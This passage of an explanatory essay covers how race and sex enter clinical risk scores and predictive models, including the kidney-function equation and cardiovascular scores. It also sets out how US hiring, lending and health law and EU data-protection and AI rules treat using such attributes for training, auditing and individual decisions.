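An estimate that is too high can delay treatment. In the United States, patients can begin to accumulate waiting time for a donated kidney once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. With the 2009 equation, a Black patient whose result was 18 before the multiplier got an estimate of 20.9 and could not yet start. In 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates who had been delayed in this way. An estimate that is too low can also cause harm, because doctors may reduce the dose of a drug or withhold it. Non-Black patients, whose estimates are now higher, may be diagnosed later.

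Inker and colleagues also found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups. Hospitals that can afford the extra test therefore have much less reason to use race.

### The disagreement over race

People who want to keep race in clinical scores argue that leaving it out misclassifies patients when groups with the same blood pressure and cholesterol have different risks, and that the error may fall on the group that already gets worse care. The kidney results and PREVENT's results for White and Korean patients show that this can happen.

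Opponents reply that recorded race is a poor guide to any one patient. Vasan and van den Heuvel argue that people with the same risk factors shouldn't get different treatment because of an attribute that exposes them to discrimination. They would replace race with the factors that likely link it to heart disease, such as access to health care, education and structural racism. Another objection, discussed earlier, is that racial classification can wrong a patient even when it improves a prediction.

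Removing race affects the accuracy of some risk scores more than others. MDedge's *No Impact of Race on Cardiovascular Risk Calculations* reports a study of 11,638 people in which removing race from the 2013 equations and adding social factors made no difference to patients' risk scores. According to Healio (2023), the researchers called for a more nuanced discussion of race if other studies confirm the result. If race adds almost nothing to a score's accuracy, as in that study, even a moderate objection to using it is enough reason to leave it out. The choice was harder for the kidney equation because removing race measurably reduced its accuracy.

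The 2013 heart equations weaken the usual case for including race, because their separate weights for each race seem to have contained a lot of noise. Supporters of race-specific scores need to show that the scores are more accurate on new patients from each group, and opponents should have to run the same test. This requires recording some patients' race even if the score ignores it.

### Training, auditing and deciding

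Developers can use group membership to train a model, to audit it, or to make a prediction about a particular person. Separate and coupled models need group membership for every prediction. A pooled model that gives extra weight to the worst-off group needs it only in training, and an audit needs it only for the people in the test data.

The law treats these uses differently. The table gives a rough outline.

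| | Training | Auditing | Deciding about a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hiring | Partly unsettled | Generally allowed | Different scores or cut-offs by race or sex banned |
| US lending | Partly unsettled | Generally allowed, but lenders often lack the data | Race and sex banned, age allowed within limits |
| US medicine | Generally allowed | Generally allowed | Allowed, subject to discrimination law |
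| EU, data on ethnicity | Allowed to correct bias, under strict conditions | Allowed to detect bias, under strict conditions | Needs another legal ground, such as explicit consent |

### Hiring and lending in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this ban in 1991, and it has no exception for accuracy. Even if a test predicted job performance differently for men and women, an employer could not use a separate cut-off for each sex. Using a separate model for each sex would almost certainly be illegal too.

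An employer may check whether a test works equally well for each group, but the law limits what the employer can do about the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because of the racial makeup of those who did well. The city could discard the exam only if it had strong evidence that using it would have exposed the city to liability. An employer faces less legal risk if it looks for a better test before anyone has been tested.

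Title VII also covers disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring such claims themselves.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, although a statistically sound scoring system may use age within limits. A lender can't have separate credit models for men and women. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also generally stops lenders from asking applicants about race or sex outside mortgage lending. It makes an exception for voluntary self-tests, but many lenders have no reliable records of race to use in an audit.

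The rules on neutral models changed in 2026. Under a final rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau will no longer use disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). The rule took effect on July 21, 2026 (Congress.wiki, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). It also restricts special credit programs that select customers by race, sex or religion (Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*).

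Suppose a lender's pooled model is much less accurate for Black applicants and wrongly rejects many of them. The Act doesn't let the lender use a separate model for those applicants, and under the bureau's new reading, the unequal results alone don't violate the Act. The lender can still look for better features or retrain the pooled model, but it has less legal reason to do so.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Mortgage lenders must also follow the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims in 2015. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the rule severely weakens the bureau's fair lending enforcement.

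### Clinical tools in the United States

American law doesn't ban race or sex from clinical scores outright. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and a 2024 Department of Health and Human Services rule under it applies this to tools that support decisions about patients. The rule requires health care providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. They had to comply by May 2025.

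This standard may allow separate equations for men and women if the hospital can explain why they are needed. A race multiplier needs more thought, especially where a race-free alternative exists. As the lending rule shows, an agency can change its position quickly, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on the 2024 version.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organizations to process certain sensitive data, including racial or ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent and providing health care. Sex and age aren't on the list, so a European hospital can split a model by sex much more easily than by ethnicity.

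Auditing for bias by ethnicity is difficult if nobody may process data on ethnicity. The EU's AI Act of 2024 therefore let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, widened this permission in 2026. The law was published on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law also postponed many obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

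The permission is now in Article 4a. According to the law firm DLA Piper, providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping the strict necessity test and clearly defining the permission's scope (National Law Review, 2026).

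A developer could rely on Article 4a to test whether a pooled model is less accurate for an ethnic minority and to retrain it if so. The article doesn't appear to cover asking each new patient's ethnicity to decide which model to use. A hospital that wanted to do that would need one of the GDPR's other exceptions and would also have to comply with discrimination law.

The law can also restrict the use of sex. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics. Insurers had to stop doing so for new contracts from December 21, 2012, even though women live longer on average and young women have fewer serious car accidents than young men.
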